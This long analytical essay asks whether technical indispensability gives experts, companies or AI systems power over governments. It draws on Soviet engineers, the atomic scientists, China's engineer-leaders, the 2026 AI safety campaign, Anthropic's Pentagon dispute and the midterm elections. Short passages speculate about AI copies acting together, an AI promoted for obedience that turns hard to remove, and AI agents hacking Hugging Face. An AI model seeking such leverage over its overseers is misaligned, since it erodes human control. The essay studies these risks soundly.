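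Ding may also underestimate how quickly AI can spread. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform American factories, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems and teach the staff to use it, so it supplies some of the skilled labour whose scarcity slowed the spread of earlier technologies. If AI came to supply most of that labour, a country's number of engineers would matter much less than its supply of chips and electricity.

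### Capacity and technology cause each other

Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effects of technology from those of state capacity. Governments that tax well can pay for shipyards, schools and research, which improve technology. Telegraphs and railways, in turn, helped ministries control distant provinces. Wealth also improves both technology and state capacity, and war can do the same.

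Gennaioli and Voth try to address part of this problem. A strong state may choose to fight more, so a correlation between wars and taxes doesn't show that wars build states. They use wars among a country's neighbours to predict how often the country itself was at war, and find that the threat of war is associated with higher revenue. But neighbours' wars predict a country's own wars only loosely, and they can affect its revenue in other ways, for example by disrupting trade. The method also estimates only the effect of war on taxation, so it can't be used to separate the contributions of guns and tax collection to a state's later power.

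AI will make state capacity and technology even harder to separate, because it can do administrative work. Danish taxpayers evade almost no tax on income employers and banks report automatically, but evade a good deal on income they report themselves. A tax office whose AI could check every invoice might collect much more without hiring anyone. The government would still need courts and police to make people pay, but it would depend on the AI to know who owed what. Whoever controlled the AI could then decide which debts officials saw.

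## Scientists and engineers who tried to govern

Governments already depend on engineers and scientists they could not easily replace, as a government that used AI to work out who owed tax would depend on that system. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1919 that such dependence could make engineers the rulers of an industrial country. Engineers kept the mines, railways and power stations running, while in his view the owners mostly held back production to keep prices high. He thought a strike by the engineers, who were well under 1% of the population, would quickly bring down the economy, and a "soviet of technicians", or council of experts, could then take over.

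Veblen did not expect this to happen soon. He thought American engineers were comfortable and obedient, and that they would need the public's consent and the active support of workers in transport and basic industry. This warning has held up better than his theory of the strike. In the episodes below, experts gained most when they built a coalition or joined a ruling organisation, and being indispensable did not protect them.

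| Group | What they wanted | Their leverage | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet engineers, 1920s | A say in economic planning | Skills that industry could not do without | Arrests, and later their jobs back |
| American technocrats, 1932–1933 | An economy run by engineers | Publicity | Nothing |
| Atomic scientists, 1945–1946 | Limits on using the bomb, then civilian control of atomic energy | Expertise, and after the war also fame and allies in Congress | Civilian control |
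| Chinese engineers, 1980s–2002 | Careers in the Communist Party | Degrees and party membership | Every seat on the country's top committee |
| AI researchers, 2026 | Slower, safer development | Inside knowledge and scarce skills | Public attention and hearings |

### Soviet engineers

The mining engineer Peter Palchinsky wanted something close to what Veblen described. He had been a deputy minister in the government that the Bolsheviks overthrew in 1917. They jailed him but soon needed his advice on minerals and planning. Palchinsky thought engineers should help decide what the country built instead of just carrying out orders. He preferred projects that suited the local geology, transport and workforce to the giant dams and steelworks that the party favoured. According to the historian Loren Graham, he drafted a letter to the head of the government arguing that technology was shaping the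 century more than communism was, but his colleagues thought it too dangerous to send.

The police arrested Palchinsky in 1928 and shot him the following year without a public trial, perhaps because he would not confess. In May 1928 prosecutors put 53 engineers and managers from the coal town of Shakhty on trial for sabotaging the mines on behalf of the former owners. The court sent 34 to prison and sentenced 11 to death, and the government executed about half of those 11. At the Industrial Party trial in late 1930, senior engineers and economists confessed to planning a coup with French help. They had supposedly chosen the industrialist Pavel Ryabushinsky as one of their ministers, but he had died in 1924.

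The confessions are worthless as evidence of what Soviet engineers wanted. Palchinsky did want influence over planning, but most of his colleagues probably just wanted to do their jobs.

Stalin was starting a huge programme of industrialisation and had very few people who could carry it out. Graham estimates that the country had about 10,000 engineers and says the police arrested several thousand of them. Industry suffered, and in June 1931 Stalin called for better treatment of the old specialists. Many went back to work, but none gained a say in planning. A state that can force experts to work does not have to share power with them. Leonid Ramzin, the main defendant in the Industrial Party trial, designed a new kind of boiler while a prisoner and later won a Stalin Prize for it. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev also worked for several years in a prison design office.

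The engineers had little leverage because they could use it only by striking together, and the government had closed their independent association. Suppose a mine employs ten engineers and needs six to keep running. The ten are indispensable as a group, but the police can arrest any four without stopping production, and the arrests frighten the other six into working harder. The officials in the ministry faced the same coordination problem.

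Copies of one AI model might not have this problem, because they would tend to make the same decision without organising. But their owner could switch them all off at once and rent a rival's model the same day, so their leverage would depend on how good the next-best model was.

Physicists did better than engineers. In 1949 party ideologists planned a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, as they had condemned genetics the year before. They cancelled it, reportedly after the head of the atomic project warned that the bomb depended on both theories. The historian David Holloway reports a story that Stalin told his police chief to leave the physicists in peace, adding, "We can always shoot them later." Being indispensable to an urgent project protected a few people and left them free to do physics for as long as Stalin needed them, but it didn't give them power over the state.

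In the longer term, the party responded by training its own experts. From 1928 it sent many thousands of young workers and party members to technical colleges. Leonid Brezhnev, who studied metallurgy, led the party from 1964, and Alexei Kosygin, who studied textile engineering, led the government. Party membership made it possible to reach high office but did not guarantee safety. Pyotr Bogdanov, an engineer and Bolshevik who had run the Russian republic's industry in the early 1920s, died in Stalin's purges in 1939.

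### The American technocrats

Howard Scott founded the Technical Alliance in New York in 1919 to measure how much energy American industry wasted. It broke up two years later without finishing its survey. In 1932, with about a quarter of American workers unemployed, Scott tried again with Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University. Their Committee on Technocracy argued that machines now produced so much that prices and wages no longer made sense. It wanted engineers to run the economy and give everyone a share of its output in certificates that represented energy. Newspapers covered these ideas heavily for a few weeks that winter.

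The committee collapsed in January 1933. Reporters discovered that Scott did not have the engineering training he claimed, and he gave a rambling speech on national radio. Rautenstrauch, who had never wanted to give engineers as much control as Scott did, broke with him days later. Scott's new organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, survived for decades but refused to take part in elections. The historian William Akin argues that the technocrats failed because they never worked out how to get power. Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in March 1933 with a large majority in Congress, could offer unemployed people jobs and relief, which the technocrats could not.

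Scott was not an outstanding engineer, so this episode is very weak evidence about technical superiority. It is better evidence about the appeal of government by experts, which attracted many people but won very little commitment from them.

Herbert Hoover, an engineer, was president throughout the craze. He had made a fortune in mining, but he became famous by organising food relief during the First World War. He then spent seven years as commerce secretary before the Republican Party nominated him for president. His career shows that technical people can win elections if they also have administrative talent and a party. But those advantages didn't prevent his landslide defeat in November 1932, when voters blamed him for the Depression.

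### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb were far better at their work than almost anyone else. They had also persuaded the government to take the idea seriously. In 1939 Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt, and Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered it by hand. Even with Einstein's name and Sachs's access, the first grant was only $6,000.

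In June 1945 a committee of scientists from the bomb project in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The government asked four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion. They replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and disclaimed any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power. Szilard then gathered 70 signatures for a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the terms of surrender and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until August, and Truman never saw it.

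Secrecy made their task almost impossible, because the scientists could not appeal to Congress or the public without going to prison. They also disagreed among themselves. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular answer, with 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, a description vague enough to include bombing a city.

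Scientists had much more success after the war. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Younger scientists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington, formed a federation and lobbied against it, even though Oppenheimer and other famous physicists at first supported the bill. They explained the bomb to congressmen and journalists, and recruited churches, unions and women's organisations. They also found a sponsor in Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted to lead on the issue. Truman dropped the War Department's bill, and in August 1946 he signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act, which gave control to five civilian commissioners.

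The scientists were no more expert in October than in June, but Congress was now making the decision in public, and they had allies who could vote. They also wanted civilian control, which many politicians wanted anyway because it moved power from generals to people the president would appoint. The scientists lost where their aims did not suit politicians. The Act kept strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst offences, and the campaign for international control that Einstein and Szilard helped lead failed.

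Oppenheimer's later career shows how much an adviser's influence depends on the people he advises. From 1947 he chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission's committee of scientific advisers. In October 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller wanted the programme and had the support of the air force, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon. Truman sided with them three months later.

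In 1954, with Strauss now in charge of the commission, a security board examined Oppenheimer's past links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. It voted two to one against him, and the commission then voted four to one to end his clearance. The only scientist on each body dissented. His clearance would have expired the next day anyway, so the main purpose seems to have been to end his influence. Oppenheimer knew as much physics as before and kept his job running a research institute, but he never advised the government on weapons again.

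### China's engineers

China is the strongest evidence that technical experts can come to rule a large country. The Politburo Standing Committee is the country's most powerful body, and all nine members chosen in November 2002 had trained as engineers, if we count the geologist Wen Jiabao. Four had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Hu Jintao, who became party leader that month, studied hydraulic engineering there from 1959 and joined the party as a student. He then spent about six years at a dam project in Gansu, where he also did some party work. In 1974, almost 30 years before he became leader, he left engineering for the provincial administration, where the party secretary, Song Ping, noticed him. Hu went on to lead the Communist Youth League and then the party in Guizhou and in Tibet, where he enforced martial law in 1989. Deng Xiaoping and other party elders put him on the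 Standing Committee in 1992.

The sociologist Joel Andreas explains how such careers became possible in *Rise of the Red Engineers* (2009), a history of Tsinghua. Students there had to compete academically, by passing exams, and politically, by joining the Youth League and then the party. The university picked promising students, including Hu, to act as political counsellors to their classmates alongside their studies. Andreas argues that China's new ruling class came from a merger of the old educated families with the Communist officials who had once distrusted them. Mao's attacks on both groups during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976 pushed them together.

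After Mao's death, Deng told the party to promote younger and better educated officials. The political scientist Cheng Li defined technocrats as officials with technical degrees and technical work experience, and found that they rose from about 2% of ministers in 1982 to about 70% in 1997. The increase came from the party's new criteria for promotion, since Chinese engineers could not have become so much more capable in 15 years.

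Zhu Rongji's career is a useful comparison because his technical ability stayed the same while his political standing changed. He graduated from Tsinghua in electrical engineering in 1951 and was already a party member. In 1958 the party labelled him a "rightist" for criticising its economic policy, and he spent most of the next 20 years in minor jobs. The party cleared him in 1978, and he became premier in 1998.

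An engineering degree did make a difference. About 40% of Chinese students studied engineering in the years when most of the nine were at university. If the party had chosen nine graduates without regard to their subject, the chance that all would be engineers was about 1 in 3,800. The choices were not independent, because people promoted their friends and former classmates, but the party clearly preferred engineers. They were useful to a government that wanted factories and dams, while law and the social sciences were politically risky under Mao.

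Still, a degree helped only people the party already trusted. China had millions of engineers in 2002, and almost none had political power. The preference for engineers had also faded by 2012, when only two of the seven members chosen for the committee had engineering degrees, and the party was no weaker for it.

An organisation could promote an AI much as a political party promotes its members, starting with small tasks and adding larger ones as it proved reliable. Choosing people for loyalty over many years can fail. Boris Yeltsin, a construction engineer, rose through the Soviet Communist Party for two decades and then banned it in 1991. Officials who promoted an AI because it had always been obedient would face the same risk, and would find the AI harder to remove once no one else could do its work.

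### AI researchers in 2026

Many of the people who build AI want governments to be able to slow it down. In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories were unusually senior for a group seeking outside limits on its own work, but Congress did not act quickly. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 4 September that politicians were busy with other matters and that the Senate was still on its summer break.

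A few days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a public post. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that researchers had quit with similar warnings before. This time, though, two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported much of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

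The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that public attention to AI risk rose sharply and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon was not solely responsible for this, since OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face and further incidents were coming to light at the same time.

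Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October. The council was considering bills that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies paid, let people sue developers for some kinds of harm, and require outside checks on some systems before anyone used them in the city. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Menin could make the companies attend even though she knew far less about AI than Coxon did.

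Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, spoke to the UN Security Council in September, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 October he went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asking people inside the companies to join groups such as LawZero, his own non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He admitted that insiders have more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough. He also rejected each company's claim that it had to win because its rivals were less responsible.

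No wave of resignations seems to have followed. One safety researcher, Joe Benton, had already left Anthropic for METR before Coxon's post, and explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. The people most likely to act on Bengio's proposal are also those who worry most about safety, so a company could lose many of its most cautious employees and keep building models at nearly the same speed.

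Staying also carried risks. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press, said they had followed the company's working norms, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is only their side of the dispute. But OpenAI fired Korbak even though he had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a role that made him unusually hard to replace.

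Later efforts relied more on numbers and money. On 13 October, 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). That week, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that campaign funds favouring AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. The funds' main opponent had started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the latest quarter. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. The statement has more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates. Anthropic went public the next day and raised a record sum (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

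After three months, it is too early to call the campaign a failure. The atomic scientists lobbied for about ten months before they got a law, and from early on they had a bill to oppose and a senator to work with. The AI researchers have been much better at getting attention than at changing what the companies build. The campaign funds look more like the coalition of 1946 than the resignations do.

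AI researchers may also have less time than the physicists had. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. With each task it takes over, fewer researchers would have to stay for work to continue, so a strike that could have halted a laboratory in 2024 might only slow it in 2027.

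## Technology companies in conflict with governments

AI companies, not their researchers, own or rent the models and the computers that run them. The companies also have money, lawyers and customers, so they should find it easier than researchers do to stand up to a government. Since 2020, companies have mostly lost open conflicts with governments that had legal authority over them and could manage without them. They have done better against governments that needed a service immediately and couldn't get it elsewhere.

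### Ant Group and Alibaba

The Chinese company Ant Group ran Alipay, an app that about a billion people used to pay, borrow and save. It planned to hold the largest share sale in history on 5 November 2020, in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Its expected valuation was about $310 billion, higher than any of China's four big state-owned banks (McGregor, 2020, *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*).

Ant was very good at judging borrowers. It used people's payment records to decide within minutes who could get a small loan, and by mid-2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer lending. But banks and investors supplied about 98% of the money, so they would bear most of the losses if Ant's software was wrong. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had founded the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in which he accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and regulators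 of holding back innovation.

On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma. Draft rules published the same day would have made online lenders put up at least 30% of the money for joint loans with banks. Ant would have had to provide roughly 510 billion yuan for its existing volume of loans, instead of 34 billion. The increase was about twice what Ant hoped to raise from its share sale. The next day, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) stopped the sale, citing the change in regulation as a reason.

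An analyst quoted by Fortune (2020) thought the regulators were putting Ma in his place. The rules also had a sound financial purpose, since a lender that risks little of its own money has less reason to be careful. But regulators had approved the listing only weeks earlier, so Ma's speech probably affected at least the timing.

Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion, and by October the company's market value had fallen from nearly $840 billion to about $442 billion, according to Fortune (2021). Regulators also reportedly told Alipay to separate its lending business and hand customer data to a partly state-owned venture (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Ma's share of the votes in Ant dropped from over 50% to about 6%, Yerepouni News reported. After a final fine of $984 million in July 2023, Ant offered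 to buy back shares at a price that valued the company 75% below the valuation in its planned listing (Murdoch and Kwok, *Alibaba, Tencent shares rise as investors bet China's tech crackdown is over*).

Ant knew far more than its regulators about Chinese borrowers, but this gave it almost no protection. It needed a licence to lend, other people's money and permission to sell shares, and officials controlled access to all three. They also took power from Ma without ruining the companies he had built. Alibaba's revenue passed a trillion yuan for the first time in the year to March 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba and Tech Peers Pivot Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Ant has become an AI developer.

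Zhang (2021) argues in *Agility Over Stability* that Chinese regulation swings between very lax and very harsh because power is concentrated in top leaders who are chronically short of information. Ant had years to grow before these leaders acted. A company or an AI that grew much faster might become indispensable while regulation was still lax.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and OpenAI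 announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created mainly for hostile foreign suppliers. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It could not easily remove them at once. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the military was using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time of the designation.

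Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk.

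The court's majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its own models was part of the risk. A developer can retrain a model or restrict what it does, so a military that relies on the model also relies on the developer's continued agreement. This applies to any supplier that keeps control of its model, hostile or not. Anthropic's control over Claude's behaviour was its main source of bargaining power, but the court treated that control as a reason to let the government exclude the company. A government that reasoned this way would have even more cause to exclude a model that seemed to have aims of its own.

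Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

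Anthropic has kept its restrictions and the Pentagon has kept its policy, so Anthropic no longer supplies the Pentagon. Losing this customer did little visible damage to Anthropic, which had its record share sale in November. But the government has not used all its powers. Before the February deadline, officials reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs.

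The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without losing much capability because OpenAI's models were nearly as good. If Claude had been several years ahead, removing it would have meant fighting with much worse software, and the Pentagon might have accepted Anthropic's terms or tried to legally force the company to hand over the model. This case is therefore weak evidence about how much power a company with an overwhelming lead would have.

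### Services that governments could not replace

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is a better example of what such a lead can do. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink to coordinate its units and direct drones and artillery. That September, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet there with explosive drone boats. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. In 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-attack in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

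Ukraine could not regulate SpaceX, and no other company had nearly as many satellites. SpaceX had so many because its reusable rockets could launch them more cheaply and more often than anyone else's. This is among the clearest cases of technical superiority giving a company power over a state at war.

Musk's power was mostly the power to withhold service, however. He could stop an attack by leaving Starlink switched off, but Ukrainian leaders angrily rejected the peace terms he proposed in October 2022 and went on fighting. He was also in a weaker position with his own government, which buys SpaceX's launches and licenses its satellites. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on Musk's goodwill.

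Cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage, can also cut off a government. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft couldn't stop the surveillance by withdrawing its services as long as a rival was willing to sell the same ones.

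Segal expects this kind of dependence to spread. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China about 15%, which leaves little for everyone else. Segal suggests that companies could deny weaker states computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Even the American government relies on private companies to develop AI. It spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. By contrast, Segal sees little doubt that in China the Communist Party is in command.

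A small country that rents all its AI from an American company also depends on the American government, which can order the company to stop serving it. That government may therefore end up controlling the company's power over foreign governments.

### Users who side with a company

Some companies can also call on their users for help. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) calls this source of influence platform power. Unlike lobbying and donations, it works even if the company does nothing. Politicians leave a service alone when people use it every day, because they expect trouble from voters if they interfere.

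Platform power requires consumers to both depend on a company and like it. Americans once depended on U.S. Steel but had no fondness for it, and parents love Lego but could do without it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that Amazon's customers both like the company and rely on it.

Users are normally hard to organise. Suppose a city wants to protect 2,000 taxi drivers by limiting Uber, which would slightly inconvenience 200,000 passengers. The drivers will turn up at the council meeting and the passengers won't, because each passenger has little at stake. Uber made it easier for passengers to act by adding a button to its app that let them object to the city government in seconds. In 2020 Uber and similar companies also put a measure to Californian voters that would exempt them from treating drivers as employees. The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, and about 59% of voters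 approved the measure.

Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between a company and its users to break down when an issue sets their interests against each other, or makes users think as citizens instead of consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through companies such as Google and Facebook. The European Parliament was already working on a privacy law that had attracted heavy lobbying but little public interest, and outrage at the revelations helped to make it considerably stronger. In Denmark, a trade union turned the argument over Uber into one about tax evasion. Its comic videos about a driver called Poul Uberman had 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

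Users also give a company less political influence when the officials making the decision don't need their votes. Airbnb's guests mostly live outside the cities they visit, so mayors have regulated it more strictly than Uber. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service in India and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against the company in 2016.

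Culpepper and Thelen think platform power probably requires democracy, so their theory doesn't predict that Ant's billion users would save it. Users didn't save Anthropic either. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, but military purchasing doesn't depend on consumers' opinions.

The examples come mostly from companies that won or lost very public fights, and the theory is offered as a way of understanding these cases, not as a tested law. It is also hard to tell whether politicians left a company alone because they feared its users or because they liked the service too.

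AI companies may have more platform power in future. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model but had to restore it for paying users within days, because so many people who had grown attached to it complained. A government that ordered a company to switch off a popular model might face similar opposition from users who vote. That opposition could protect the model whether or not it was dangerous.

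### Companies whose investment a government needs

A company's investment can protect it in much the same way as its users do. A finance minister might consider a tax on data centres that would raise $5 billion. If the minister expects companies to respond by building elsewhere, losing the government $8 billion in other taxes, the minister will drop the idea without any lobbying. Political scientists call this structural power. Charles Lindblom described it as a "punishing recoil", in which policies that businesses dislike automatically reduce jobs and growth. Structural power varies a great deal, because governments and companies usually depend on each other.

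China's treatment of technology companies gives some evidence of both the strength and the limits of structural power. By May 2022, two indexes of Chinese technology shares had fallen by around two-thirds from their February 2021 peaks, according to Fortune (2022), and the government had begun to sound friendlier. A ChinaFile contributor thought that China's leaders were relaxing their policies partly to restore confidence in a weakening economy, but expected the campaign to wind down anyway because it had already ended many of the practices it targeted. Investors may have shortened the crackdown, but they did not restore Ma's voting power.

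In the United States, the main source of structural power in AI is the construction of data centres. The prospect of losing that construction did little to sway local voters, who went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A finished data centre employs few people, and residents blame data centres for higher electricity bills, so they may welcome a company's threat to build in another county.

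National politicians have more to lose. Goldman Sachs warned after the election that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that technology shares fell sharply that week on fears of slower construction. If Congress now weakens its plans in order to protect the boom, it will have yielded to the companies' structural power. A company has the most leverage before it builds, because it can't move a finished data centre to another country.

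### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors tried to turn wealth into political power more directly in the midterm elections. Developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the vote, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily against a few critics in 2024 to make other politicians afraid of being targeted next.

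AI companies were on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, got most of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules and received support from Amodei and others at Anthropic. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a related non-profit, on condition that the money did not go to elections. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry.

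By 6 November super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million, of which Gage attributes $27.9 million to the industry side and $44.4 million to its opponents. Gage also recorded the results in the general election:

| Group | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Strict safety rules | Four named Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
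| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Punishing allies of the industry | All ten people they opposed lost |

The industry's largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina that her party would normally win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls it the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered. Gage counts two more, in North Carolina and Montana. Hashim and Gage may partly be using different definitions, since the group's money in North Carolina had gone to a primary, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

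These results are weaker evidence about the effect of money than they seem, because Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives and nine of the ten people whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Public First's record is the most informative because it backed candidates from both parties, with money from the same donors and for the same purpose. The Democrats it backed won and nearly all the Republicans lost, so a candidate's party clearly mattered more than the group's support.

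It is also unclear how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. People asked directly about an issue tend to say it matters, so the poll probably overstates AI's effect on the vote. Chow (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, *Time*, 2026) thinks anger over data centres helped Democrats, but Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests.

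Money may have had more effect in the primaries, where voters can't choose by party. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on them. Of this, $21.3 million went to a single Democratic primary in New York, for or against Alex Bores, who had written a state law on AI safety. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. The industry's money may not have decided the result, because Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman. A critic of Leading the Future told Axios that the group's failure to celebrate suggested it knew it wasn't responsible (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

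Afterwards the industry became more cautious. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its advertisements often didn't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

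White argues that groups give to safe candidates to reward loyalty and to make their record of winning look impressive, so the money is not necessarily wasted. A super PAC with a frightening reputation can influence politicians it never spends money on, so a public defeat can weaken its influence beyond the race it lost. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry less, and thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. If such a law passes in 2027, it will be better evidence of the industry's weakness than the election results.

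Public First's founder, Brad Carson, told NOTUS before the election that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But by Gage's count, the industry side spent less on the elections than its opponents did, so the midterms didn't settle whether public opinion can beat a side that spends more.

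### Influence without an open conflict

All these conflicts became public, which makes them a poor sample for judging corporate influence. Suppose companies disagree with governments 100 times and get their way privately in 80 cases. The other 20 become public, and governments win 15 of them. Someone who relied on the news would conclude that governments win three-quarters of the time, although companies got what they wanted in 85 of the 100 cases.

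This kind of influence is easy to miss. The technology industry lobbied against Bores's state bill, and before New York's governor signed it in December 2025, she cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. That change may have helped AI companies more than Bores's defeat six months later, but it attracted much less attention.

Governments also get their way without open conflict. In September 2021, Alibaba promised to spend 100 billion yuan on China's campaign for "common prosperity", without a public order. Other companies presumably drop plans because they expect a regulator to object. So the hidden cases don't all favour companies, and nobody knows what proportion do.

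The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is one possible sign of industry influence. Its commitments are voluntary, and companies usually prefer such commitments to laws because they can't be fined for breaking them. In December, the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had until the end of the year to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

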